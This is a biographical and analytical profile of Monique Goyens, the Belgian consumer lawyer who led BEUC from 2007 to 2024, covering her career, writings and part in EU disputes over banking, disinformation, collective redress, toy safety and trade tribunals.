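# Monique Goyens: consumer lawyer and Director General of BEUC, 2007 to 2024

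## Career: from consumer law research to the head of BEUC

Monique Goyens is a Belgian lawyer who led BEUC, The European Consumer Organisation, as Director General, the head of its staff, from 2007 until she retired in 2024. BEUC is a Brussels federation that represents national consumer organisations, such as UFC-Que Choisir in France and Which? in the United Kingdom, to the institutions of the European Union. During her tenure the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (2016), its main law on personal data, then new rules for online platforms, and then the AI Act (2024), which sets duties for artificial intelligence systems according to the risk of their use. BEUC lobbied on all of these, as well as on older subjects such as food, toys, cars and bank accounts.

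### Law school and the research centre

In *When I was a student I got the consumer law virus* (2021), an interview with EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, Goyens says she chose law school because of a commitment to justice that she already felt as a child. Consumer law, which protects people when they buy from businesses, was still a rare specialism in the early 1980s. A professor who was, she says, one of fewer than ten teaching it in Europe asked her to help as an intern at an international conference on the subject. A few months later she asked him to recommend her for an internship at the European Commission. He instead offered her a post at the Consumer Law Research Centre, and she accepted without hesitation.

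She does not name the professor or his university. *Monique Goyens*, a short biography on the website of CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, lists an LLM (a master's degree in law) from the Catholic University of Louvain. Louvain had a consumer law centre, the Centre de droit de la consommation, so the post was probably there.

Goyens left research because the field offered few researchers a stable long-term career. She wanted to stay in the field, so she decided to change perspective and become a consumer advocate. Her path from there to the top job at BEUC in 2007 was longer and less direct than it appears in the interview.

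### Between research and the top job

Goyens first worked for BEUC almost two decades before she led it. She headed its legal department from 1989 to 1993, according to *Commissioner Meglena Kuneva welcomes appointment of Monique Goyens as new Director General* (2007), a notice in the Brussels news bulletin Agence Europe. BEUC's anniversary booklet, *60 years young, 60 years strong* (2022), puts the entire staff at ten at the end of the 1980s, so the legal department can hardly have had more than a few people.

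In November 1990 BEUC asked the Commission and the national governments to make a high level of consumer protection an explicit objective of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. The Maastricht Treaty gave consumer policy a legal basis in 1993, and in the same year the Community adopted a directive against unfair terms in consumer contracts. The booklet links the treaty article to BEUC's lobbying but does not credit any individual, and Goyens's role in that lobbying is unknown.

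In 1993 Goyens also published an article on European consumer policy subtitled "A practitioner's view". Her job at BEUC had made her a practitioner, but she left that year, and it is unclear whether she signed the article as a BEUC lawyer or from her next post.

According to Agence Europe, her next post was head of a European affairs project at the "Consumer Rights Centre". This may well be the Louvain centre under another translation, since the French *droit* means both "law" and "right". If so, she went back to a research institution after four years of advocacy.

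By 2005 she was working outside the consumer field, as Secretary General of the University Commission for Development (CUD, from its French name). CUD was a standing commission of the council that brought together the nine universities and university faculties of French-speaking Belgium, and it ran partnerships with universities in developing countries. The June 2005 issue of its quarterly bulletin, *échosud*, names Goyens as *éditeur responsable*, the person legally responsible for a Belgian publication. The issue has articles on a rural development centre in Laos, support for the Lao national university's libraries, and a course in managing natural hazards whose students came mostly from Africa and the Caribbean. Running a secretariat for nine institutions with their own interests must have been some preparation for running BEUC.

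Her published biographies give no dates for the European affairs project and no starting date for the CUD post, so only the order of her jobs from 1993 to 2005 is reasonably certain. They also mention no work at a Belgian consumer association. As far as is documented, her early career was in research, European-level advocacy and university cooperation.

### What BEUC is and who pays for it

BEUC stands for Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. Consumer organisations from the six states of the European Economic Community founded it on 6 March 1962. Sicco Mansholt, the commissioner for agriculture, had urged them to unite, warning that the common market protected consumers less well than producers. Volunteers ran it from The Hague, and its early work was mostly on food prices. By the end of the 1970s it had moved to Brussels and had one full-time employee, its director. In 2022 it had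 46 member organisations in 32 countries, including non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Individual complaints, such as one about a faulty washing machine, go to the national consumer organisations rather than to BEUC. These organisations have daily contact with consumers and test products themselves, and BEUC takes up the wider problems that their work reveals. For example, UFC-Que Choisir reported that customers were paying huge sums in roaming charges, the fees for using a mobile phone abroad. BEUC then filed a formal complaint with the Commission about the tariffs, which were high and looked suspiciously alike among the operators within a country. The Commission announced action in 2007, and the charges ended in 2017. Goyens compared the arrangement to an iceberg, with BEUC as the visible tip and its members as the larger part below the water.

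The members also control the organisation. They decide its priorities at two General Assemblies a year, according to BEUC's *How we work*. Between assemblies, an Executive manages BEUC. The General Assembly elects this Executive, made up of representatives from ten member organisations, for four years. Its tasks, listed in BEUC's *Executive*, include proposing the work programme for the Assembly's approval and appointing the Director General. A Director General is therefore an employee of the members. The positions Goyens presented in that role were theirs as well as hers, so it is hard to tell from BEUC's official statements alone what she personally thought.

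Much of Goyens' job was to represent BEUC by lobbying the EU institutions, speaking to the press and sitting on outside bodies. CEER's *Monique Goyens* (2024), a biography on the website of Europe's energy regulators, mentions two advisory seats and her role as co-chair of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a network of EU and US consumer organisations. Encompass' *Monique Goyens* adds that she chaired Finance Watch, a public-interest group on financial regulation. She also had to manage a multinational staff and help vet BEUC's funders. Under the rules in BEUC's *How we are funded*, the Director General and the project development team carry out the day-to-day checks on funders, and the Executive approves every new one in advance. BEUC automatically refuses money from companies and from organisations with strong ties to them.

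BEUC's *Financial Information* gives the income for 2024, the year she left, as €6,812,002:

| Source of income | Share |
|---|---|
| EU operating grant | 35.2% |
| Projects with foundation funding | 29.9% |
| Membership fees | 27.6% |
| Projects with EU funding, won in calls for proposals | 4.5% |
| Other | 2.8% |

Full members pay 0.45% of their own income and affiliate members 0.30%, so the richer organisations carry most of the membership income.

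About two fifths of the money thus comes from the EU, whose decisions BEUC exists to influence. According to the European Commission's *European and international consumer organisations*, the Commission subsidises only two of the four European consumer federations it works with: BEUC and ANEC, which represents consumers in the drafting of technical standards. Goyens and BEUC's president, Arnold Koopmans, defended the grant in their foreword to the anniversary booklet, arguing that it allows BEUC to be an independent voice against a far better resourced corporate lobby. That is a fair answer to the worry about business influence, but BEUC's conduct is better evidence that it can oppose the Commission while receiving the grant. It has opposed Commission proposals outright, including a major one early in Goyens's tenure.

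### How an EU law comes about

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. It usually consults first, partly through expert groups, which are panels of outside specialists and interest representatives. The proposal then goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Both can amend the text, and both must approve the same version before it becomes law. Their negotiators usually meet with the Commission behind closed doors to settle a compromise. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets out what the states must achieve through their own national laws.

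An organisation like BEUC can try to influence each of these stages, as it did with the Consumer Rights Directive. In 2008 the Commission proposed to revise four directives and to give up minimum harmonisation, which lets each country keep stricter rules than EU law requires. BEUC objected that consumers in several countries would lose protection. The 2011 directive was much narrower and covered only distance and doorstep selling. BEUC presents this as a success, and it may have been one, but governments with stricter national rules presumably had their own reasons to resist.

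### Director General, 2007 to 2024

Agence Europe reported Goyens's appointment on 30 May 2007. She was due to take over that October from Jim Murray, who was retiring. Meglena Kuneva, the commissioner for consumer policy, welcomed the choice in a press release.

BEUC's staff roughly doubled under her, from 28 at the end of the 2000s to 48 a decade later and 57 in 2022, while its membership rose from 34 organisations to 46. The staff had already almost tripled between the end of the 1980s and the end of the 2000s. The change in the kind of work BEUC did is perhaps more telling. In 2011 it launched its first coordinated enforcement action, in which eight members either alerted their national authorities or went to court over Apple's practices on product guarantees. In the 2022 foreword, Goyens and Koopmans wrote that consumer rights are "a sterile beauty" if nobody enforces them.

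On 25 March 2024 BEUC (2024) announced that its Executive had appointed Agustín Reyna as the next Director General. Reyna took over on 15 June 2024, and Goyens, who had led BEUC for a little under 17 years (rounded up to 17 in BEUC's *Annual report 2024*), was to assist until the end of October. Accounts that say she started in 2008 or left in 2023 are wrong. BEUC announced that her deputy, Ursula Pachl, was stepping down in the same year, so the organisation lost its two most senior figures within months of each other.

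The Executive had used a recruitment agency but chose an insider. Reyna, an Argentine-born lawyer, joined BEUC in 2010 and had built up its work on competition law, including its interventions in the EU's cases against Google, Amazon and Apple. Like Goyens, he had run BEUC's legal work before leading the organisation. He told Armangau and Kroet in a Euronews interview, *New head of consumer group has AI, telco regulations in sights*, that he would not change much in the management but would have to adapt to a more right-leaning European Parliament. He was still Director General in July 2026, according to a biography from EFSA (2026), the EU's food safety authority, whose management board he had joined that year.

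In the March 2024 announcement, Goyens said she looked forward to retirement "with mixed feelings" and would go on defending consumer values. She now sits on the board of Transport & Environment (T&E), a federation of environmental organisations that campaigns for cleaner transport. T&E's *Monique Goyens*, her biography as a board member, gives no date for her arrival but traces the connection to her time as head of BEUC, when she often dealt with T&E because she wanted transport policy to take account of consumers. She believes that billions of people will have to change how they travel, and that they will do so only if it is easy, affordable and fun.

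## What she argued in her own articles and interviews

Goyens wrote for almost forty years, mainly for economists and consumer lawyers. Her articles and interviews are the best guide to her own views, but from 2007 she signed her work as head of BEUC and often used it to argue for BEUC's demands.

### Early writings, 1983 to 1993

Goyens's earliest known publication is *Bibliographie sur le droit de la consommation dans la Communauté européenne* (1983), a bibliography of consumer law in the European Community covering 1980 to 1982. She compiled it with the consumer law centre in Louvain-la-Neuve, so her research post was almost certainly there.

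At BEUC she turned to the single market, in which goods, services, capital and people would move freely between member states. The Community aimed to complete it by the end of 1992. That year she published an article on the challenge that consumer protection in this market posed to the Community's agenda. In 1993 she published "Cross-border disputes: A legal quagmire", which Ervine and Hunter (1994) cite in their study of British consumers, *Completion of the Internal Market and Consumer Protection*. Her other 1993 article, subtitled "A practitioner's view", has a more hopeful main title, "Where there's a will, there's a way!"

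### Two decades of the single market, 2011

*The European Single Market* (Pelckmans, Goyens and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the single market shortly before its twentieth anniversary. Goyens argued in her contribution that consumers had gained much less from it than promised. Policymakers had expected open borders to increase competition, which would lower prices and improve products. In her view, competition also requires customers who can move between sellers, but the EU had concentrated on the mobility of companies.

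Goyens accepted that a small firm might reasonably refuse to send a few parcels abroad, but she objected to large retailers dividing up the market to charge more in some countries. For example, if a shopper in Belgium found a lower price on a retailer's French website, the retailer could work out her country from her credit card and send her back to its more expensive Belgian site, restoring a border that governments had removed. If she did manage to buy abroad and the product failed, she had to pursue the foreign retailer, even when the manufacturer had a branch in her own country, and many people in that position gave up.

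Goyens wanted consumers to have a right not to face discrimination because of where they live, and manufacturers as well as retailers to be liable for faulty products. She also wanted compatible electronic equipment and online services, so that people could change provider, and collective redress, in which one organisation takes legal action for many consumers at once.

She also defended minimum harmonisation, the principle at stake in the dispute over the Consumer Rights Directive. She admitted that it leaves companies facing different rules in different countries, but valued it for raising protection in weaker countries without lowering it in stronger ones. She called full harmonisation "a disguised instrument to promote trade interests". Her position is hard to reconcile with her wish, in the same article, to treat Europe as a single jurisdiction, because having different rights in each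 country gives consumers one more reason not to shop across borders.

Three years later, in *Why consumers should be at the heart of TTIP*, Goyens (2014) made a similar objection to a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States. She argued that the negotiators were trying to cut costs for companies and giving too little thought to how consumers would benefit. She did not oppose freer trade as such, and asked for lower import duties, cheaper transatlantic phone calls and a shared alert system for contaminated food.

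### Behavioural economics and the limits of disclosure, 2018

In 2011 Goyens criticised the "myth" of the rational consumer, who needs only adequate information to choose well. She made this her main subject in *Using Behavioural Economics For Rather than Against Consumers* (2018). Behavioural economics studies the predictable ways people depart from rational choice. For example, they tend to accept whatever option is preselected. Governments can use this knowledge to help people choose well, but she pointed out that companies had been using it for decades to sell things, with sweets at the checkout, prices of 9.99 and offers that expire soon.

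Her most useful example is dynamic currency conversion. When a traveller from the euro area takes out cash in London, the machine offers to charge her card in euros instead of pounds. The offer is often the default, and it feels safe because she sees exactly what she will pay in a currency she knows. According to Goyens, who cites a BEUC factsheet, people who accept pay 5 to 10% more than those who decline. On a withdrawal worth €200, that is €10 to €20. Goyens put the choice to some senior EU policymakers, in what she admitted was an anecdotal test, and all of them would have accepted.

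The machine accurately shows the traveller in this example the price in euros, but she has no comparison with the cost of paying in pounds, which is hard to work out at a cash machine. A rule that only required more text on the screen might therefore change very little. Goyens asked the Commission to ban the practice in its current form. As a fallback, she suggested banning only the worst versions, allowing a reasonable fee for the convenience, and presenting exchange rates and charges in a standard way that officials had first tested on consumers.

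Goyens thought EU law relied far too much on giving consumers information. Its benchmark, which the Court of Justice supports, is an "average" consumer who is always informed and circumspect. Legislators who believe in this consumer tend to answer each problem with more information, until there is too much to read. In 2016 BEUC's Norwegian member organised a public reading of the terms and conditions for all the apps on an average smartphone, and it took 27 hours. Once they have provided the information, policymakers can say they did their best and a bad choice is the consumer's fault. Goyens saw the same failure in data protection law, where the right to consent had in practice led to pre-ticked boxes and terms that few people could understand.

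Even simple information can mislead if companies choose the format. The British "traffic light" label gives food a red, amber or green mark for nutrients such as sugar and fat, based on the amount in 100 grams of the product. Six multinational companies proposed to base the colours on a portion instead. A manufacturer could then remove a red mark by declaring a smaller portion, without changing the food.

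Goyens's alternative was to regulate the choice itself, and she found two precedents in EU law. The Consumer Rights Directive requires a customer's express consent to paid extras, which deals with the airline's pre-ticked box for travel insurance. The Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 created a basic bank account with a card, transfers and online banking, and banks may not tie other products to it. She also thought legislators should sometimes ban overly complex products, and that they should check how real consumers respond to a planned rule before adopting it.

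This gives a lot of power to whoever designs the choices. According to *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging*, both advocates and critics of such policies have largely neglected who does the nudging. Goyens's test on real consumers would reveal honest mistakes, but it would be less effective against officials who listen too closely to industry, and she believed there were many such officials.

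### Digital markets, 2020

Goyens published two texts on the digital economy in 2020. One was an article in the *Journal of Consumer Policy*, "Effective consumer protection frameworks in a global and digital world", about how rapid technological change affects consumer protection. Specialists disagreed at the time about whether digital business needed new law or whether existing law was mostly sufficient. BEUC had already addressed the subject in *The challenge of protecting EU consumers* (2018), a contribution to a United Nations meeting on consumer law.

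The other text, *Making Markets Work for Consumers* (2020), was a paper on competition law for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Goyens wrote it with Agustín Reyna, who later succeeded her. They argued that competition authorities often act too late in digital markets, because these markets can "tip" to a single company. A 2019 BEUC report, *The Role of Competition Policy in Protecting Consumers' Well-being in the Digital Era*, explains the mechanism in more detail. Goyens wrote the preface, and Reyna and the Oxford professor Ariel Ezrachi were the project team.

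When people choose a messaging service, for example, they join the one their friends already use, so the largest service attracts the most new users (a network effect). More users also generate more data, which the company can use to improve the service and sell advertising. It can then make leaving difficult, for instance by preventing its users from exchanging messages with people on other services. Past a certain point the market has tipped, meaning that even a better rival has little chance.

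An order to stop an abuse may come too late. In the Google Shopping case, Google used its dominance in search to win market share for its own price comparison service. By the time an authority forbids such conduct, competitors, often start-ups, may have gone out of business, and the company keeps the users and data it has gained. Ending the abuse prevents further harm but, as Goyens and Reyna put it, "rarely reinstates the original market conditions".

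They therefore wanted authorities to design remedies that help competitors enter and grow, and to monitor whether they work. Where a remedy depends on people switching, they said, the authority should test it on real users first, since a company that controls the interface can make switching tedious. They suggested a behavioural unit within the Commission's competition department. They also supported a proposed "New Competition Tool", modelled on the British authority's powers, that would let the Commission correct structural problems that existing competition law did not reach. They wanted regulation to prohibit some conduct in advance, such as a dominant platform favouring its own services under specified conditions.

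It is hard to tell how much of this was Goyens's own thinking. The competition theory is probably more Reyna's than hers, because the paper's central dilemma, whether to trust the market to correct itself or to intervene, appears in very similar words in the 2019 report. The warning that authorities cannot assume consumers are "well-informed and circumspect" is much closer to her 2018 article.

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in December 2020 (Cauffman and Goanta, 2021, *A New Order*), less than three months after the paper appeared. The paper can hardly have prompted the plans, since it already mentions the "upcoming" Digital Services Act.

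### Industry influence and women in finance, 2021

In her 2021 interview with EIOPA, Goyens said the biggest challenge of her job was the "immense influence" of industry on regulators in all sectors. She complained of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. She was also tired of hearing the same "crying wolf" arguments from business representatives whenever a new rule might make their work a bit harder. But Goyens, who led a lobbying organisation herself, called it "totally legitimate" for decision-makers to take account of all interests.

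She gave no example of a captured regulator or a false alarm in the interview. Her 2018 article includes a possible example of capture, the food industry's successful campaign against compulsory colour-coded labels in the EU's 2011 food information law. The campaign shows that the industry had influence, but it is less clear that this was capture, because legislators may have found some of the objections convincing.

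In the interview, which was part of a series on women in insurance, Goyens also said that women in the EU received pensions about 35% lower than men's on average, mainly because they earned less during their working lives. She argued that closing the pension gap would require closing the pay gap. She wanted more women on the boards of financial institutions and supervisory authorities, and suggested that "perhaps" some of the imbalances behind the global financial crisis might have been avoided with more women on the boards of banks and insurers. The claim needs that qualification, because she cited "countless studies" linking women in finance to better risk management but named none.

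Goyens recalled the half-amused smiles of men when she first walked on stage for panel discussions. At financial events she often opened with a joke about being the only person not in a dark suit, and she wore colourful clothes on purpose so that she could make it. She advised young women never to give up their financial independence.

### The case against consumer rules

Foxall (1978), in *Towards a Balanced View of Consumerism*, questioned the consumer movement's attitude to the costs of protection and concluded that it leads to decisions made for consumers rather than by them. Both points apply to Goyens's proposals. Companies have to pay for compliance and may raise prices to cover it. A ban also takes a product away from people who understand and want it, such as a traveller who knows that currency conversion is expensive but prefers to see the price in euros.

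Goyens has a good answer to the concern that her proposals restrict choice. The basic bank account adds an option, and requiring express consent still lets anyone who wants travel insurance buy it. She argued that most people have simple financial needs, which the abundance of complex products does not serve. Bans are harder to defend on grounds of choice, but her fallback proposal on currency conversion would let travellers keep the service for a reasonable fee.

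She is less convincing on what regulation costs companies. She acknowledged that badly designed laws can burden industry without helping anyone, but she proposed checking how consumers behave, not what companies pay, and gave no estimates of compliance costs. Her best reply is that weak enforcement also harms businesses, because it rewards companies that break the law at the expense of those that obey it. Business representatives have made the same point, according to BEUC's *Modernising consumer protection enforcement in the EU* (2025).

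If an industry has "cried wolf" before, that is a reason to check its figures, but its latest warning may still be true. The case for her proposals is strongest where a rule changes a default or adds a standard product, because people can still choose something else. The case for outright bans depends heavily on costs that she did not estimate.

### What stayed constant and what changed

Goyens's most persistent concern was that consumers have rights they cannot use. It runs from the "legal quagmire" of 1993 to her 2018 account of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. She argued that American buyers received compensation quickly because they could bring class actions, while many Europeans had to sue alone. In November 2020 the EU adopted Directive 2020/1828, which provides for collective actions for both injunctions and compensation (*The CPC Network Consumer Protection EU Style*, Kluwer Competition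 Law Blog, 2021). This met a demand she had made since at least 2011, but BEUC still considered enforcement a weak spot in 2025.

Her view of the main obstacles facing consumers changed more. In 2011 she saw these mostly as borders, including those that companies had rebuilt for themselves, and she wanted to help people shop across them. By 2018 she was more worried about how companies present choices, which can mislead people just as easily when they shop in their own country. In 2020 she and Reyna were concerned about markets that might soon offer no real choice, where the authorities would have to act before consumers could.

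## Her part in EU disputes over banks, platforms, trade and product safety

As head of BEUC, Goyens took part in several long disputes over EU law, usually against opponents with far more money. Press statements and news reports show which groups she joined, what she asked for and, in one case, how she voted, but they cannot show that she changed a law, because other campaigners often wanted the same thing and governments and the European Parliament made the final decisions.

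### Separating banks' trading from deposits

In the financial crisis of 2008, governments used taxpayers' money to rescue banks whose failure might have brought down others. Many were universal banks, which take deposits and make loans but also trade in securities. Investors charge a bank less interest if they expect the state to rescue it, so this implicit guarantee works as a subsidy. It also encourages the bank to take risks, since taxpayers may bear the losses.

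In 2012 Michel Barnier, the commissioner for the internal market, asked an expert group led by Erkki Liikanen, governor of the Bank of Finland, whether the EU should change the structure of its banks. He appointed Goyens to the group "in a personal capacity", according to BEUC's *Monique Goyens appointed to High-level Expert Group* (2012). But the Bank of Finland introduced her as the representative of 42 national consumer associations, and she saw her mission as representing consumers and taxpayers.

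The group reported in October 2012. Its main recommendation, listed in the European Commission's *Reforming the structure of the EU banking sector* (2012), was that banks be required to move proprietary trading, in which a bank trades with its own money, and other high-risk trading into a separate legal entity. That entity could have stayed in the same banking group but could not have used insured deposits to fund itself.

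The rule was meant only for banks that traded heavily. Supervisors would add up a bank's assets held for trading or available for sale. If the total exceeded either €100 billion or 15 to 25% of the bank's assets, they would examine whether the bank traded enough to require separation.

In her statement on the group's report, BEUC's *Liikanen Group Report* (2012), Goyens argued that separating deposit banking from trading would protect depositors from trading losses and end the unfair advantage that banks with an implicit guarantee had over those without one. She considered the plan balanced because it exempted small banks and let deposit banks keep some trading on behalf of clients. She also warned that the financial sector would put "tremendous" pressure on lawmakers. She thanked her colleagues for respecting the consumer perspective, but it is unclear whether she changed any of the recommendations.

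### Finance Watch and the defeat of the bank bill

In June 2010, 22 members of the European Parliament who worked on financial law called for an independent counterweight to the banking lobby. This led to the creation of Finance Watch, which started work in 2011 with BEUC among its founding members. At the launch, Goyens complained that the rules of the financial system had "all too often served only the financial industry" (BEUC's *Foundation of Finance Watch* (2011)).

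By January 2013 Finance Watch had 42 organisations and 28 individuals as members, and its staff included former bankers and a former financial industry lobbyist. Goyens held BEUC's seat on the unpaid board. Finance Watch's *Finance rules the world. Let's change the rules* (2012) lists her as vice chair under Ieke van den Burg, a former MEP. A 2014 conference biography describes her as chair, but a 2018 biography does not mention the post. The board set the organisation's direction, while the Secretary General ran its advocacy and usually spoke for it.

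The Commission received 540 replies to its 2013 consultation on bank structure. Of these, 439 came from individuals, 433 of whom supported reform. Most of them had copied or shortened Finance Watch's own response, according to the European Commission's *Summary of replies to the stakeholder consultation on structural reform*, so the figure is better evidence of Finance Watch's success in mobilising people than of public opinion. Goyens had endorsed the Liikanen plan as a compromise, but consumer associations regarded it as the minimum and preferred a stricter split, such as putting trading and deposits under different owners.

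Most banks and many of their corporate customers opposed separation. BusinessEurope (2014), the European employers' federation, wrote to Barnier two days before he published his bill. It argued that a growing company needs loans and protection against changes in interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices, and that a single bank that knows the company can provide both more cheaply and judge its credit quickly. Large banks can also use their balance sheets to underwrite a company's share or bond issue.

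The Liikanen group had partly met this objection by letting deposit banks serve clients. But it wanted to move market-making, in which a bank stands ready to buy and sell securities, into the trading entity. This might have made financing more expensive for companies, a cost Goyens did not address in her statement.

Barnier's bill of 29 January 2014 was stricter than the Liikanen plan on proprietary trading, which it banned outright for the largest banks. It was weaker on other risky trading, because supervisors could, but did not have to, require banks to separate it if they saw a threat to financial stability (European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation on structural measures improving the resilience* (2014)).

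The bank reform plans drew criticism from both sides. Agence Europe's *Opposition to bank reform plans* (2014) reported that Christian Noyer, governor of the French central bank, called the ideas irresponsible. Finance Watch approved of the objectives but objected that national authorities would decide on separation, when important governments had already promised to support their big banks.

The Parliament's economic committee then amended the bill to let supervisors choose other measures, such as higher capital requirements, instead of separation. On 26 May 2015 the committee rejected this version by 30 votes to 29, with one abstention. According to Agence Europe's *Back to the drawing board for bank structural reform* (2015), the left, which wanted stricter rules, had voted with Eurosceptics and the far right.

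BEUC welcomed the result. Its *Structural banking reform* (2015) blamed industry pressure for hollowing out the bill and urged the Parliament to try again. The European Banking Federation's *EBF urges rethink of BSR after ECON vote* (2015) instead warned that the reform could reduce European investment capacity by 5%, or almost €100 billion in the long term, but did not explain the calculation.

National governments' draft of June 2015 set the threshold at €70 billion of trading or 10% of total assets, but let supervisors respond with closer supervision or higher capital requirements instead of separation, according to Euromoney's *EU reforms run into regulatory conflict*. The Parliament never agreed on a position. In October 2017 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the bill, and it did so in July 2018. It explained in its *Commission Work Programme 2018* (2017) that it foresaw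 no agreement and that other measures, especially common EU bank supervision and a system for winding up failed banks, had largely dealt with the risk.

Goyens therefore lost on the group's central recommendation. The Liikanen group had also supported "bail-in", which makes a failing bank's creditors bear losses before taxpayers do, and the EU adopted rules for it in 2014. But the Commission had proposed those rules in June 2012, four months before the group reported, so the group can claim little credit for them.

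### The 2018 expert group on disinformation

In January 2018 Goyens joined another Commission expert group, on "fake news". Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for digital affairs, had convened it after the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election. Its 39 members included academics, broadcasters, press groups, Reporters Without Borders, and employees of Facebook and Google.

The main dispute was about advertising. Platforms earn more from advertising when people view and share posts, so a false story that attracts attention can be as profitable as a true one. Goyens and some other members wanted to know whether competition law could help. They had in mind a sector inquiry, in which the Commission's competition department investigates a whole market and can then open cases against individual companies.

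The group instead recommended more transparency, better media literacy and a voluntary code of practice for platforms. Goyens voted against its report, *A multi-dimensional approach to disinformation* (2018). She explained in BEUC's *European Commission's expert group tackling fake news misses the point* (2018) that the report made many useful recommendations, but she called ignoring the platforms' business model "head-in-the-sand politics". She doubted that media literacy courses would reach the people most likely to believe false stories, and did not think consumers should have to debunk the stories themselves.

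Other members judged the compromise differently. Reporters Without Borders supported the report despite some misgivings, according to Agence Europe. In the Reuters Institute's *Six Key Points from the EU High Level Group's New Report*, five members emphasised its wide support, from the largest technology companies to journalists, academics and civil society. The platforms were more likely to cooperate with a plan they had accepted, but such a plan was also less likely to threaten their income. Marietje Schaake, a liberal MEP outside the group, agreed with Goyens that the report had left out the advertising models.

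In May 2019, Goyens made a much more serious accusation, telling the journalists' network Investigate Europe, "We were blackmailed." openDemocracy published the network's article under the title *Facebook and Google pressured EU experts to soften fake news regulations*. She recalled that after members of the group raised competition policy, Facebook's chief lobbyist, Richard Allan, told her during a break, "if you go in that direction, we will be controversial." The group never held the proposed vote on competition tools.

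Those words alone are closer to a warning of opposition than to blackmail. Stronger evidence of blackmail comes from another member, who spoke anonymously because the group had signed a confidentiality clause. This person said Allan threatened to end Facebook's support for journalistic and academic projects if the discussion of competition tools continued. Facebook at first declined to comment, then told BuzzFeed News that the account was "a deliberate misrepresentation of a technical discussion" about how to bring the group together. Google declined to comment.

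Goyens had not mentioned any threat in her March 2018 statement, possibly because of the confidentiality clause. At least two members described pressure from the platforms, which gives her account some support, but only Allan and the people he spoke to know exactly what he said.

She also complained that some members did not know that others worked for organisations with funding from the platforms. At least ten organisations in the group had received money from Google. One was the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which was due to have received almost €10 million by 2020 for its annual report on digital news. The institute had declared this funding to the Commission in its application, and Gabriel's office said it had checked applicants for conflicts of interest. The Commission may therefore have known about funding that some members did not know about.

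Divina Frau-Meigs, a media sociologist in the group, defended the integrity of its academics but thought such funding could still lead to self-censorship. Her explanation is more plausible than outright bribery and does not assume anyone acted in bad faith.

The platforms presented their voluntary code in autumn 2018. A "Sounding Board" of media, academic and civil society representatives, including BEUC, had reviewed it and found no measurable objectives or means of enforcement. In BEUC's *Disinformation* (2018), Goyens concluded that companies earning money from advertisements next to false stories were badly placed to solve the problem. In 2019, she called the code "total crap" and "just a fig leaf".

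EU law later moved towards her position. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and to consider how their advertising systems contribute to those risks. It does not impose a general ban on advertising based on users' behaviour, and it regulates the platforms through supervision rather than the competition inquiry she had asked for.

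### Volkswagen and collective redress

In September 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe. American owners received offers of compensation or a buyback under a 2016 settlement. Volkswagen offered European owners a technical repair and denied that it owed them compensation.

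Goyens used this contrast in 2018 to argue for collective redress. Few owners will sue a large manufacturer for a loss of perhaps a few thousand euros, but an organisation that represents thousands of them can spread the cost of lawyers and experts. BEUC's members brought group actions where national law allowed them. In Germany, which introduced a new procedure in 2018, the consumer federation vzbv reached a settlement in 2020 worth about €830 million for some 260,000 owners. Many owners elsewhere had no comparable procedure.

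The Commission proposed an EU-wide system in April 2018. Business groups feared American-style litigation, in which lawyers and investors might profit from weak claims because companies would rather settle than risk a trial. The directive that the EU adopted in November 2020 therefore allows only approved organisations to bring the actions, generally requires the losing party to pay the winner's costs, and lets courts check whether an outside funder has a conflict of interest. Member states decide whether consumers must join an action or are included unless they opt out.

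The new rules were a success for BEUC's campaign, but they came late for the drivers whose experience had shown the need for them. The rules apply only to actions brought from 25 June 2023, almost eight years after the scandal became public. The scandal probably did more than any lobbyist to persuade governments, although BEUC had spent years explaining what they could do about it.

### Connected toys and product safety

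In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, published tests of internet-connected toys. One was My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions through a phone app. It accepted Bluetooth connections without a password, so a stranger nearby could use a phone to listen to the child or speak through the doll. BEUC raised the findings at EU level, and consumer organisations complained to authorities in several countries.

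The doll was hard to deal with under product safety law, which had developed mainly to prevent physical injuries such as choking or electric shock. Germany banned Cayla in February 2017, but under a telecommunications law against disguised listening devices. Authorities already had many ordinary hazards to handle, and in 2017 they reported more than 2,000 unsafe non-food products to the EU's rapid alert system, according to BEUC's *Press releases*.

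BEUC wanted the EU to treat poor cybersecurity as a safety problem. Manufacturers generally preferred separate laws for the two subjects, to avoid overlapping requirements. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 largely adopted BEUC's approach. It requires safety assessments to consider a product's protection against outside interference, if such interference could make the product dangerous. It also requires online marketplaces to act within two working days when an authority orders them to remove a dangerous product.

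The regulation began to apply in December 2024, after Goyens retired. It covers toys only where the EU's separate toy safety law leaves a gap, so it would have a limited effect on another doll like Cayla. The Norwegian tests also deserve much of the credit for the campaign.

### Investor tribunals in the transatlantic trade talks

Goyens sat on the Commission's advisory group for the planned EU-US trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). BEUC and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue opposed the agreement's investor tribunals.

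Under such a system, a foreign company can claim compensation from a government before international arbitrators rather than in national courts. For example, Philip Morris used an investment treaty to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging. It lost in 2015, but only after four years of proceedings. Consumer groups feared that the risk of expensive claims would deter governments from making new health or safety rules. They also objected that foreign investors would have a privilege that domestic companies and consumers lacked.

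The Commission replied that investors needed protection against unfair treatment and that the agreement could explicitly preserve governments' right to regulate. A consultation in 2014 drew almost 150,000 replies, mostly hostile and many of them sent through campaign websites. The Commission then proposed a permanent investment court with appointed judges and an appeal stage. This addressed complaints about arbitrators who also worked as lawyers for investors, but foreign companies would still have had their own court.

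The TTIP talks stopped after Donald Trump's election in 2016, and in 2019 EU governments declared their negotiating mandate obsolete. BEUC got the result it wanted on TTIP's tribunals but lost the benefits Goyens had hoped for, such as cheaper transatlantic calls. The EU kept the investment court and included it in its agreement with Canada.

### Criticism of BEUC as an EU-funded lobby

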